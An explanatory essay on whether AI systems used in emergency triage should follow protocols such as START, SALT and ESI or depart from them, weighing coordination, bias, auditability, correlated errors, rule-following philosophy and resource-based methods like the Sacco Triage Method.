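# Protocol fidelity versus independent judgment for AI in emergency triage

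## How emergency triage protocols work

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when staff cannot treat all of them at once. Ambulance crews do it at the scene of a crash and nurses do it at the door of an emergency department, usually with the help of a protocol, a written procedure that turns a few observations of a patient into a priority category. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can now read a case description, reason about it in words, and apply a protocol. It can also pick up facts about the patient that the protocol does not cover, and its own reasoning may then lead to a different category. The people who build and deploy such a system have to decide beforehand what it should do when this happens. They can have it give the protocol's category regardless, follow its own reasoning, or depart from the protocol only within limits. Protocols contain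 less than most people would guess, and a sensible choice among these options depends on what is in them.

### What the sorting is for

Triage only makes sense when resources are scarce. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as matching categories to urgency so that limited time, staff and equipment produce the greatest overall survival. Undertriage gives a patient too low a priority, delaying care they need now. Overtriage gives a patient too high a priority. This usually doesn't harm that patient, but it takes up a surgeon or an ambulance that somebody else needed. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) cites a synthesis of earlier disasters in which patient outcomes worsened almost linearly as overtriage rose.

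A busy emergency department is only mildly short of resources, and the goal remains the best outcome for each patient. A nurse sees each patient within minutes of arrival and assigns a level, which largely determines how long and where the patient waits. The nurse can take a pulse and a temperature, ask questions, and reassess the patient an hour later. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, reports that in the United States the most urgent patients see a doctor within minutes, many of the least urgent go to a separate fast stream, and the 50 to 70 percent in the middle face long waits and an uncertain course.

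A mass casualty incident is an event with more casualties than the responders at hand can treat at once. Lerner and colleagues point out that thirty casualties are a different problem with four ambulances than with sixteen. Responders want much the same information as on an ordinary day, but they have less time to gather it, and their goal changes from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. Ambulance crews in the United States also have little practice at these decisions because they rarely make them outside drills.

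According to ASPR TRACIE's *trauma care and triage*, guidance from the US health department, research indicates that triage is most effective when experienced providers use their clinical skill, and that written tools mainly help people who do not routinely sort trauma patients. A protocol for a bombing has to work for a frightened crew in the dark who have never done the task for real, so its designers keep the questions few and easy to answer.

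### START

Staff of a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*, a study that tests language models on the protocol, call it the most widely adopted standard in the world. The responder works through five checks in order and stops at the first one that yields a colour:

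1. Can the casualty walk? If yes, the tag is green (minor).
2. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the responder opens the airway. If breathing then starts, the tag is red (immediate). If it does not, the tag is black (deceased or expectant).
3. How fast is the breathing? Above 30 breaths a minute, the tag is red.
4. Is blood reaching the limbs? If the wrist has no pulse, or if colour takes more than 2 seconds to return to the skin after the responder presses it (capillary refill), the tag is red.
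5. Can the casualty follow a simple command? If not, the tag is red. If so, the tag is yellow (delayed).

Two test cases from Hagiwara and colleagues show how the checks work. A 70-year-old man with a crushed leg cannot walk, but he breathes 22 times a minute, his capillary refill takes one second and he obeys commands. He passes every check after the first and receives a yellow tag. A woman under debris is not breathing, but starts to breathe when a rescuer opens her airway. She receives a red tag at the second check, regardless of her pulse. The procedure takes about 30 seconds per casualty, according to a simulation study that Lerner and colleagues review.

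Each check stands in for something that would take longer to measure. Somebody who gets up and walks when told to must have enough blood reaching the brain and be able to understand a command. Measuring blood pressure is too slow with dozens of people on the ground, so crews check the wrist pulse instead. They also check whether a patient can follow commands instead of using the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness that crews often calculate wrongly under stress. Capillary refill, another of these checks, is impossible to judge in the dark and misleading in the cold, so some later protocols have dropped it.

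The rule also varies slightly between studies, because researchers who apply START after the fact have to rely on what the hospital recorded. For example, *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, a study of earthquake victims, used a systolic blood pressure above 80 in place of the wrist pulse.

Each colour has a meaning separate from the checks used to assign it. Hagiwara and colleagues gave their models instructions from an earlier benchmark that define a minor casualty as one whose condition is unlikely to get worse over days. A delayed casualty has serious injuries but should remain stable for several hours. An immediate casualty needs medical attention within an hour to survive, and an expectant one is unlikely to survive given the injuries, the care available, or both. START's cut-offs are a quick way to guess which definition fits. The guess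 may be good for most casualties, but the five checks don't guarantee that it is.

START also does not account for available resources. A casualty who does not breathe after the responder opens the airway gets a black tag whether there are three other casualties or three hundred. The protocol does not rank people within a colour either, so a crew with ten red-tagged casualties and two ambulances has to choose among them by some other means.

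### SALT

A committee funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/transport) to give the United States a single national triage guideline. The committee reviewed nine existing systems and concluded that none had enough evidence to serve as the standard. It then combined the parts it judged best into a new protocol and, as Lerner and colleagues acknowledge, relied on its members' opinion where data were lacking. Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* presents SALT as a revision of START, although START remains in wide use.

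In the first stage, a responder calls out for everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot, then asks the rest to wave. Responders then assess people individually, starting with those who lie still or have obvious heavy bleeding, followed by those who wave or move with purpose, and then those who walked. This first stage sets only the order of assessment, and nobody receives a tag during it. The committee chose this approach because critics of the older systems had pointed out that people who can walk may still have injuries that need immediate treatment.

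The individual assessment begins with treatment. A responder who has the training and the equipment at hand may control major bleeding, open the airway (with two rescue breaths for a child), release trapped air that is compressing a lung, or inject an antidote to a chemical agent. Each of these takes seconds, and the responder chooses a category only afterward.

A casualty who is still not breathing is tagged black (dead). For everyone else, the responder checks whether the casualty obeys commands or makes purposeful movements, has a pulse in the limbs, is free of respiratory distress, and has any major bleeding under control. If all four are true, the responder tags the casualty green (minimal) if the injuries are only minor and yellow (delayed) if they are not. If any of the four is false, the responder judges whether the casualty is likely to survive given current resources. Those who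 are likely to survive are tagged red (immediate). The rest are tagged grey (expectant), which means they are alive but responders will not try to save them while others with better chances are waiting.

SALT requires a kind of judgment here that START does not, because its chart gives no cut-off for survival. Lerner and colleagues write that the definition of expectant could and should change with the size of the incident, the resources available, and the responder's training and comfort with the category. The same wound may therefore be tagged red at a two-car collision and grey after an earthquake. The committee expected some first responders to find this judgment too hard, so it allowed them to withhold the grey tag and use red until someone with more training arrives. Responders should also reassess casualties tagged grey as help arrives and change their category if they can now be treated.

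SALT also relies on judgment for "minor injuries only" and, less obviously, for "respiratory distress", where START uses a number. In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020), three trained raters used SALT to sort the records of 247 injured children, imagining each time that the incident had 10, 100 or 1,000 victims. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 in the smallest scenario and from 0.05 to 0.36 in the largest. As the imagined number of victims grew, the raters called more injuries minor, but the share they marked expectant hardly changed, even though that category is the one meant to depend on scarcity. Three people reading charts from one trauma centre provide weak evidence about crews in the field, but the result is consistent with what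 one would expect from a protocol that leaves its hardest question to the rater's judgment.

### The Emergency Severity Index and crisis standards

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse goes through four decision points. At point A, the nurse assigns level 1 to a patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. At point B, the nurse assigns level 2 to a patient who should not wait because of a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress. At point C, the nurse predicts how many resources the patient will use, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs. A patient expected to use none is level 5, and a patient expected to use one is level 4. If the nurse predicts two or more, the nurse goes on to point D and checks the patient's vital signs before assigning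 level 3. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* gives the limits as a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 percent. If a patient is outside these limits, the nurse must consider level 2 but does not have to assign it.

So the everyday scale relies on the nurse's judgment at almost every step. ACEP Now calls this a weakness because intuition introduces bias and variation. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023), which announced the fifth edition of the ESI handbook, emphasized training nurses to use the existing steps accurately.

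Crisis standards of care are publicly adopted rules for allocating treatment when a disaster makes normal care impossible. They go further than sorting patients by urgency because they determine who goes without a scarce treatment such as a ventilator, so people dispute both their content and the authority behind them.

### A man who walks out of the smoke

Firefighters bring a man out of a smoke-filled building along with many other casualties. He can walk and talk, but his voice is hoarse and his nostril hairs are singed.

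Milton-Jones, Soussi and colleagues (2023), in *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management*, asked fifteen specialists which findings justify a suspicion of inhalation injury, meaning damage to the airway from hot gas and smoke. Fire in an enclosed space, singed nasal hair and hoarseness all qualified. Delay is dangerous because the airway lining swells over hours. According to *Medical and Surgical Care of Critical Burn Patients*, the swelling advances quickly in the first 24 to 48 hours and often ends in a sudden, complete blockage. By the time a patient is visibly struggling to breathe, the airway may be too narrow for a doctor to pass a breathing tube easily.

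START gives this patient a green tag at the first check because he can walk. The later checks would not have helped. If a broken ankle had kept him from walking, he would have been tagged yellow, because his breathing rate was 22, his pulse was good and his head was clear. No step involves listening to his voice or looking at his nose. The cut-offs therefore make him minor, a category meant for patients whose condition is unlikely to get worse over days, although he plainly does not fit that description.

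SALT does somewhat better, though how much better depends on who is holding the chart. He walks when told to, so he goes to the back of the queue for assessment, but a responder does eventually examine him before giving him a colour. None of the lifesaving interventions applies, since his airway is open for now. He is breathing, he obeys commands, he has a pulse and he is not bleeding. From there he can end up in any of three categories:

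- A responder who sees no laboured breathing and no serious burns decides that his injuries are minor only. He is green, as under START.
- A responder who knows what hoarseness means after a fire agrees that he is not yet in respiratory distress, but does not accept that his injuries are minor. He is yellow.
- A responder who treats the hoarse voice as the beginning of respiratory distress answers no to one of the four checks. He is likely to survive with treatment, so he is red.

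Someone with the medical knowledge would probably choose yellow, but that may still be too low a priority, since the yellow (delayed) category is for casualties who should stay stable for several hours. SALT allows responders to choose the right category but doesn't direct them to it.

On an ordinary night in an emergency department, he would be more likely to get a high priority. ESI's point B covers high-risk situations, and a nurse who suspects inhalation injury could reasonably put him at level 2. Taiwan's five-level scale explicitly lists suspected inhalation injury at level 2, as Ng, You and colleagues (2018) report in *Introduction of a mass burn casualty triage system in a hospital*. Their paper also shows how such a patient can be missed when casualties overwhelm a hospital. After a powder explosion at a water park near Taipei injured 499 people in 2015, triage nurses at one hospital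 improvised a simpler, three-level scheme. They assigned one patient with burns over 20 percent of the body to the lowest level because the patient was fully conscious, breathed normally and had no burns to the head or neck. Six hours after the explosion, that patient became short of breath and needed a breathing tube and intensive care. Ng and colleagues do not say whether smoke or heat had injured the airway, but they warn that inhalation injury can begin with a normal breathing pattern.

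START had this problem at the same disaster. *Factors influencing the pre-hospital management of civilian burn mass casualty incidents* (Lindquist, Al-Azzawi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 37 burn disasters, describes an account of the explosion in which START undertriaged inhalation injuries, patients got worse unexpectedly, and responders departed from the protocol as they went. People with severe burns often stay alert and mobile long enough to escape, as the review notes from a café fire in the Netherlands, so being able to walk is a particularly poor sign of safety after a fire.

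Not every hoarse survivor should have a red tag. *Positive signs on physical examination are not always indications for endotracheal tube*, a study of patients with facial burns at one trauma centre, reports that a warning sign does not always mean the patient needs a breathing tube. If forty people come out of the same building coughing and hoarse, moving them all to red makes them compete for treatment with people who are bleeding to death. The man's signs justify having someone competent check his airway early, but START and SALT have no category for patients who need an early check.

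### Errors and departures

Whether the man with the green tag was undertriaged depends on the reference standard, the answer against which a triage decision is marked. Green is correct if the standard is the tag that START gives, but it is undertriage if the standard is an expert panel's opinion or what happened to his airway by the next morning. Studies use all of these standards, and Lerner and colleagues conceded in 2008 that the field had no accepted measure of a correct decision in a mass casualty incident. A figure for triage accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard the study used.

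A wrong category can result from an application error, which means that someone carried out the protocol incorrectly, for instance by giving a casualty a black tag without first opening the airway. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, Kman, Way and colleagues (2025) gave 282 paramedics, medical students and other responders a short lesson on SALT, then put them in a simulated subway bombing with eleven casualties. The participants matched an expert panel's category for 75.8 percent of casualties, overtriaged 10 percent and undertriaged 8.7 percent. They categorized the dead casualty correctly 96 percent of the time, but delayed casualties only half the time. Much of the shortfall is presumably application error, though SALT leaves room for judgment, so some of it may be honest disagreement with the panel.

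A design error is a wrong category that the protocol assigns even when the responder follows it correctly. The hoarse man's green tag is a design error, so better training in START will not prevent it. The rates of such errors for each protocol vary widely between studies.

Protocol fidelity means assigning the category that the protocol gives, even when other information points to a different one. A departure means deliberately assigning a different category. An upward departure gives the patient more priority, and a downward departure gives less. For example, a paramedic makes an upward departure if she knows that START makes a patient green but tags him red because of how his voice sounds. A departure can correct an error in the protocol's design or introduce a new mistake.

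Protocols differ in what counts as a departure. Tagging the hoarse man anything but green departs from START. A responder using SALT can decide that his injuries are not minor and tag him yellow while still following the protocol, because SALT allows the use of medical knowledge that START excludes. An AI system told to "follow the protocol" therefore has almost nothing to decide for itself under START but a good deal under SALT, including who is likely to survive.

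### Advising and deciding

AI can have an advisory or an autonomous role in this process. In the advisory role, it proposes a category or flags a concern, and a clinician assigns the category. ACEP Now argues that data-driven decision support of this kind helps most at triage, where time is shortest and decisions vary most. In the autonomous role, the system assigns the category itself, and the patient is treated accordingly unless someone later intervenes.

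Much of the research on language models tests something closer to the second role. Hagiwara and colleagues instructed the model to act as a doctor at the scene of a stadium bombing, send each casualty to one of four zones, and give its reasoning. They did not allow it to decline to choose. These are written exercises with no real patients, but the format includes no human clinician.

Applying START on its own hardly requires a language model, because its five checks have fixed cut-offs and are easy to code. The same researchers used an ordinary program to check that each tag agreed with the casualty's recorded signs. A language model becomes useful when the input is a paramedic's spoken description rather than a row of measurements. But that description would also contain the words "hoarse" and "singed nostrils", so a system that can interpret it well enough to apply START will often have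 enough information to doubt the result.

For the man from the fire, an advisory system can avoid the dilemma. It can report that START classifies him as minor, add that his voice and nostrils suggest an airway injury, and leave the choice of colour to the paramedic. An autonomous system has to choose green or another colour itself, and the next crew to meet him will act on that tag. In practice the two roles overlap. A paramedic with 30 seconds per casualty may accept whatever appears on the screen, in which case the advisory system has effectively made the decision. An autonomous system can be instructed to pass certain cases to a person, much as SALT lets an unsure responder hold back the grey tag until a more experienced colleague arrives.

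## The case for holding AI to the protocol

Some groups that build triage software already hold it to a protocol by taking the final decision away from the language model. Noora Health is a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, in which a language model reads each message and rules written by clinicians determine whether it is an emergency. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to telephone triage. The model answers the questions in the guidelines that telephone nurses use, and a fixed procedure turns the first "yes" into a recommendation. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, takes the milder position that AI should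 help dispatchers apply the ESI and START triage protocols without replacing their judgment.

People who hold this view can accept that protocols are sometimes wrong, as when START gives the wrong tag to the hoarse man from the fire, and still think that a system free to correct such cases would do more harm than good.

### What a tag tells the next crew

A triage tag saves time only if the next crew can act on it without repeating the assessment. The crew loading ambulances and the hospital clearing its operating rooms rely on red meaning the same thing, whoever assigned it. If an AI system at one exit of a stadium tags casualties by its own criteria while paramedics at the next exit use START, the ambulance crews and the hospital can't use the tags to compare the two groups.

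The United States has tried to solve a version of this problem among human responders. The committee that developed SALT knew that imposing it everywhere would force local, state and federal agencies to change their practices significantly. So in 2009 a second group, with 30 members, began work on the Model Uniform Core Criteria, a list of 24 requirements that any mass casualty protocol should meet. Agencies could then keep different protocols and still sort people similarly. *Model Uniform Core Criteria for Mass Casualty Triage* (2011) explains that this consistency matters because disasters often cross jurisdictional lines and bring together responders who use different tools.

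The Model Uniform Core Criteria require five categories with fixed colours, lifesaving treatment before categorization, and an individual assessment of everyone, including people who can walk. Responders must be able to answer each check with a yes or no, without counting or timing vital signs. START fails that requirement because responders count breaths, yet in a 2008 survey, 34 of 40 states reported that they required START or its version for children, or used it more than any other system. *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2014), a report by FICEMS, the federal committee that coordinates emergency medical services, recommended that states adopt protocols based on the criteria. Thirteen national organizations had endorsed the criteria by then.

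The committee acknowledged that most of its criteria rest on indirect evidence and consensus, and that nobody had shown that patients do better under a compliant protocol. It argued for uniformity so that responders from different agencies could work together, which is a reason to follow a common protocol even if it is mediocre. In *Major Incident Triage Tools* (2023), NHS England went further and told hospitals to replace their existing methods with one tool for health service responders and a ten-second tool for anyone who reaches casualties before them. In field tests, users said the shorter tool gave them "a shared mental model and common language".

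In practice, tags are less uniform than this argument assumes. *A translational triage research development tool*, a literature review, found 17 triage systems for mass casualty incidents and no global consensus. Responders may also ignore the formal systems. *Triage in Action* (2025), a review of recent military incidents, found that responders did not use coloured tags and five-category protocols in 93 percent of cases, and preferred simple divisions such as urgent and non-urgent. The US military's guidelines now recommend a simpler scheme based on clinical judgment. Civilian crews work under different conditions, but an AI system that follows the official protocol perfectly could still triage patients differently from the people around it.

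The American criteria fix what each colour means, but they also require responders to change a patient's category as the patient's condition and the available resources change. A hospital can therefore read red as "needs treatment now and can probably survive", but cannot infer that the patient was breathing more than 30 times a minute. By that standard, an AI system that moves the hoarse man out of green may be using the colours more faithfully than START does. The coordination argument is strong against an AI system that gives the colours its own meanings, but weaker against one that departs from START while keeping their shared meanings. Even then, a crew trained on START may suspect a mistake and spend time reassessing the man.

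### Equal treatment

None of START's five checks concerns who the casualty is. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that limiting the assessment to objective criteria minimizes subjective judgment and sociocultural bias. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves, but the mechanism is plausible. A language model given a full description may also learn that the patient is homeless or drunk, and such details could change its estimate of urgency for no medical reason. Researchers have tried to measure this bias in AI triage.

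Noora Health's experience suggests that rules can also make triage more consistent across scripts. Its patients usually write Indian languages in Roman script. Jagga and colleagues cite a study of real messages about pregnancy in which this script lowered a model's accuracy score by up to 24 points, even when the model had correctly understood the patient. The model erred in the final judgment, a step that Noora Health now handles with rules. Two patients who report the same symptom in different scripts therefore get the same answer, provided that the model recognizes the symptom in both messages.

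A protocol cannot correct biased inputs. If speech recognition software mistranscribes a caller's words because of their accent, the system will correctly apply the protocol to the wrong facts.

Identical rules can also affect people differently. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of crisis technology, argues that every triage system contains assumptions about which signs indicate urgency and whose condition is easiest to read. Under START, a deaf casualty who doesn't respond to a spoken command may get a red tag without needing one. A wheelchair user who cannot walk and has only a scratched arm would be tagged yellow, while someone who can walk would be tagged green with the same scratch. A system held strictly to the five checks would not make the allowances that a sensible paramedic would make in both cases.

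A protocol makes unfairness easier to find, though it does not guarantee fairness. Anyone can read START and see the problem with the walking test, whereas finding a similar problem in a language model takes a large experiment. This advantage mostly disappears with ESI because it leaves so much to the nurse's judgment.

### Checking decisions afterwards

Noora Health rebuilt its system because staff could not work out why the old one made mistakes. In the first version, the model compared each message with a list of danger signs, decided whether it was an emergency, and wrote out its reasoning. Nurses could flag a wrong answer, but finding the cause meant reading the model's reasoning one message at a time, which was impractical with so many messages. Any change to the model's instructions might also cause errors in cases it had previously got right, so the team had to rerun a full evaluation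 each time.

In the new version, the model matches the patient's words to a list of 184 symptoms and notes relevant facts, such as the stage of pregnancy. An ordinary program then applies the clinicians' rules, which initially numbered 231. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. When the system makes a mistake, staff can see whether the model mistranslated the message, missed a symptom or got the context wrong, or whether a rule was wrong or missing. Clinicians have added 48 rules since launch without changing the model's instructions.

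The redesign also improved accuracy, and the gain came from writing down the clinicians' knowledge as rules. On 427 test messages, the share of emergencies that the system caught rose from 56.5 to 81 percent. When the researchers gave the rules to the old design and let the model decide, it caught 83.7 percent, which is not a statistically clear difference from the redesign. Moving the decision into a separate program made errors traceable, at 1.5 times the cost of letting the model apply the rules itself.

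Janiszewski and colleagues report a more dramatic result. Their system chose the correct recommendation in 95 percent of 566 written cases, while the same model without the guidelines did so in 47 percent and overtriaged 44 percent. But the publisher of the guidelines wrote those cases, each to test one guideline question, and the study scored answers against the same guidelines, which the unaided model never saw. The result is good evidence that software can follow a complicated protocol and show which question settled each case, but it doesn't show whether callers would be better off.

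An audit against the protocol has the same limitation, since the hoarse man's green tag would pass. An auditor needs to know what happened to patients later to find those the protocol failed.

An AI can also be auditable if it is allowed to override the protocol. A system could record START's tag, its own tag, and the finding that made them differ, such as a hoarse voice after an indoor fire. Reviewers could check that record far more easily than pages of reasoning. However, the recorded finding might not be what drove the decision, since Jagga and colleagues cite research showing that explanations produced after the fact are unreliable for individual patients.

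### The same mistake everywhere

Clinicians often disagree about triage, as the three raters who applied SALT to injured children did. This is usually a problem, but it also makes them less likely to all make the same mistake. If a nurse at one hospital underestimates how urgently a certain kind of patient needs care, a nurse at another may not. A single model used at both hospitals will probably make the same mistake in both places.

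Suppose that twenty hospitals each receive one patient with the same unusual symptoms. If each hospital's nurse independently has a 10 percent chance of mis-sorting the patient, the nurses will mis-sort about two patients on average, and there is practically no chance that they will mis-sort all twenty. Now suppose that all twenty hospitals use the same model, and there is a 10 percent chance that it mis-sorts every patient with those symptoms. The expected number of mistakes is still two, but there is now a 10 percent chance of twenty. This matters most in a disaster, because hospitals that could absorb a few patients wrongly tagged red may not cope if the same error fills all of them at once.

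There is reasonable evidence that models' errors are patterned in this way. Janiszewski and colleagues ran their unaided model repeatedly and concluded that its errors were systematic rather than random. Hagiwara and colleagues found that each of the six models they tested had its own characteristic mix of mistakes. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes one such pattern. The researchers gave models triage conversations piece by piece, 425 of them simulated and 50 written by clinicians. The models fixed on the patient's main complaint and failed to take proper account of what emerged later. Someone who comes in with a sore shoulder and mentions breathlessness several questions later might be at risk in every department using such a model.

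However, a protocol also repeats its mistakes, as START would with every survivor like the hoarse man. So repetition is an argument against letting a model depart from the protocol only if the model's shared errors are worse than the protocol's or harder to discover. They are probably harder to discover. START's checks are public, so critics could spot the weakness of its walking test. A model's blind spots are found only through testing or harm, and a new version may have different ones. But a developer who finds a blind spot may be able to fix it at every site, while changing a protocol means retraining every crew, which FICEMS thought could be the largest cost of its own reform.

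### Keeping a rule where it misfires

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the more general argument for following rules that sometimes fail. He describes a rule as a generalization that people keep applying even when it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. An official who waives it for every fifteen-year-old who seems responsible is treating it as a rule of thumb. Similarly, START's first check relies on the generalization that people who can walk are not badly hurt. An AI system that assigns green to a walking patient only when it independently agrees that the patient is not badly hurt is not really following START.

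In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99 percent of cases. He thinks it would be "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule when we have worked out the consequences, trust our own impartiality, and know that breaking it will do more good this time. A system that recognizes the signs of a burned airway in a patient and tags him green anyway looks like a clear example.

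But Smart accepts that people should often follow rules when they have no time to think or when their reasoning may be biased. He compares rules to a table that sailors use to find their position. If the table is right 99 percent of the time and a direct calculation is always right, a sailor who has done the calculation would be foolish to prefer the table. But if sailors often make mistakes in the calculation, they may do better to follow the table even when the two disagree. Lack of time is a good reason for a hurried paramedic to rely on START but a poor one for a computer, although both risk making mistakes when they reason case by case.

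Schauer answers by comparing policies over many cases, including those where someone makes an exception by mistake. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure expected to make six mistakes in a thousand to one expected to make ten. To use invented figures, suppose that a triage protocol mis-sorts 100 of every 1,000 casualties. An AI system corrects 80 of those errors but also wrongly overrides 10 percent of the 900 correct tags. It removes 80 mistakes and adds 90, so the total rises to 110, even though the system judged almost nine in ten casualties correctly. If the protocol mis-sorts 200 casualties instead, the same system removes 160 mistakes and adds 80, so the total falls to 120. This counts all mistakes equally, which is unrealistic because missing a dying patient is usually worse than treating a stable one too soon. The case for fidelity therefore depends heavily on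 how often the protocol is wrong and how often the AI makes bad exceptions. Older research comparing formulas with clinical judgment addresses a related question.

Schauer also distinguishes the person making a decision from the person designing the system they work in. A paramedic who is confident that START is wrong may be right to break it, but the official who wrote the rules may still be right to forbid breaking them, because some paramedics will be just as confident but wrong. Schauer saw that this ban is hard to enforce on people, since few institutions want to punish someone whose disobedience saved a life. Software designers can avoid this problem by building a system that cannot disobey, as Janiszewski and colleagues did.

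A rule can have force without being absolute. In Schauer's account of American law, judges generally follow a rule unless a quick look reveals a very strong reason not to, so they let slightly wrong results stand and set aside only egregious ones. Schauer also doesn't think rules are always desirable, because how tightly they should bind people depends on the mistakes those people are likely to make in a particular setting. If an AI system's exceptions turned out to prevent more harm than they caused, his argument would favour allowing them.

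## The case for letting AI depart from the protocol

START has only five checks because a frightened person has to remember them. A computer can store thousands of rules, recalculate every casualty's priority each minute, and track the ambulances at the same time. If the checks are crude mainly to suit human memory, an AI system held to them makes the same errors without needing the simplicity. Such a system could keep the colours' usual meanings while assigning casualties to them more accurately.

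### What a short protocol leaves out

START discards most of what a responder measures. A casualty who breathes 31 times a minute gets the same red tag as one who breathes 50 times, while a casualty at 29 passes the breathing check, as does one at 12. The casualties at 29 and 31 are in almost the same condition, yet one may be tagged yellow and the other red. START also ignores age and type of injury. The tag records a casualty's condition at a single moment, so it goes out of date unless someone comes back to check.

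START also assigns colours without accounting for how many ambulances and hospital beds are free, and it leaves the order within a colour to the crew. An article from the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network describes an exercise in which several groups of responders chose the order in which the same patients should leave the scene. One group put patients 22 and 30 first, and the others put them last or next to last. This is an anecdote, and the article promotes a rival method, but one would expect such disagreement when a protocol puts many people in one category without ranking them.

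The strongest objection to protocols is that they mostly rank patients by how ill they are now, when the aim is to save as many as possible. A patient who will survive even after a long wait gains nothing from going first, and neither does one who will die anyway. Patients whose chances of survival fall most while they wait should go first, and they may not look the sickest. SALT's grey category only partly addresses this problem.

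### The Sacco Triage Method

The mathematician William Sacco developed a triage method that makes this calculation explicitly. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) describes its objective as maximizing expected survivors given limits on transport and treatment. A responder scores each casualty's breathing, pulse and best movement in response to a command or pain. A statistical formula converts the score into a probability of survival, and the method estimates how that probability will fall as the casualty waits.

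In a simplified form, let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that casualty *i* survives if they leave the scene in period *t*. Let *x*ᵢₜ equal 1 if casualty *i* leaves in period *t* and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the values of *x* that

maximize Σᵢ Σₜ *p*ᵢ(*t*) *x*ᵢₜ

subject to three conditions:

- Each casualty leaves once: Σₜ *x*ᵢₜ = 1 for every *i*.
- The ambulances have room: Σᵢ *x*ᵢₜ ≤ *a*ₜ, where *a*ₜ is the number of places in ambulances leaving in period *t*.
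- The hospitals can cope: Σᵢ *x*ᵢₜ ≤ *h*ₜ, where *h*ₜ is the number of patients from that period whom hospitals can treat on arrival.

Suppose one ambulance is available now and another later, each with room for one patient. In this invented example, patient A has a 90% chance of surviving if sent now and a 50% chance if sent later. Patient B, who is sicker, has a 40% chance if sent now and a 35% chance if sent later.

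| Who goes first | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the sicker patient | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 |

Waiting lowers A's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and B's by only 5, so sending A first would save about 35 more people in a hundred such cases. START may well tag both patients red, and a crew that then takes B first because B is sicker will make the worse choice.

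The right order also depends on when the second ambulance arrives. Suppose it is only ten minutes away, and in that time A's chance of survival falls to 0.88 and B's to 0.36. Sending B first now gives 1.28 expected survivors, and sending A first gives 1.26. The patients and their vital signs are the same as before, but the right order has reversed, so no protocol based only on the patient can get both cases right. A responder using SALT might tag B grey, which gives the right order when the wait is long, but the chart has no rule for how a ten-minute wait should change the decision.

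An explicit objective also makes it possible to measure how well a triage plan did. HMP Global Learning Network's *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster*, which argues for Sacco's patent-pending method, objects that colour-tag triage is supposed to do the greatest good for the greatest number but has no way of measuring it. That criticism is fair, although a calculated number of survivors is only as reliable as the probabilities used to produce it. Whether survivors are the right thing to count is a moral question. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is studying a related question in its In the Moment programme, which examines whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI aligned with them.

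Emergency services have been slow to adopt the Sacco method, partly because of its complex calculations. A computer removes that particular obstacle.

### Ranking patients without diagnosing them

A responder using triage categories turns observations into a label, then uses the label to decide who goes first. Operations researchers Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem tested whether a similar intermediate step helps or hurts when AI sorts chest X-rays. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage*, an October 2026 newsletter from their business school, describes two algorithms. One diagnosed the patient from the X-ray, as a radiologist would, and then assigned a priority based on the diagnosis. The other assigned a priority directly from the image. The direct algorithm significantly reduced total waiting, on a measure that counts delay as worse for more urgent patients.

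Reducing an uncertain image to one diagnosis can hide a serious possibility. Suppose one patient's X-ray indicates a 45 percent chance of a collapsed lung and a 55 percent chance of nothing wrong, while a second patient definitely has bronchitis. An hour's wait does 10 units of harm to someone with a collapsed lung, 1 to someone with bronchitis and none to a healthy person. An algorithm that picks the most likely diagnosis classifies the first patient as healthy and ranks the second one first. An algorithm that weighs the harm from waiting ranks the first patient first, because that patient's expected harm is 4.5 and the second's is 1. Van Mieghem says that what matters is "the cost of making the wrong patient wait too long", which differs from diagnostic accuracy.

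START's colours can lose information in the same way. A walking patient who is probably fine but has a small chance of a closing airway gets the same green tag as one who is certainly fine. The X-ray result shows that accurate labels do not always produce the best queue, but it does not prove that dropping the colours would help in a disaster, where crews work from vital signs and a few words of history.

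### Better formulas or free judgment

Both of these methods are fixed procedures. The Sacco method gives the same answer whenever the scores and resources are the same, and an ambulance service could adopt it as its protocol. An AI that applied it faithfully would then be following the protocol. Much of the argument so far therefore supports replacing START with a better protocol as much as it supports letting an AI overrule it. A better formula would also keep much of what advocates of fidelity want, because auditors could rerun it and every site could use the same version.

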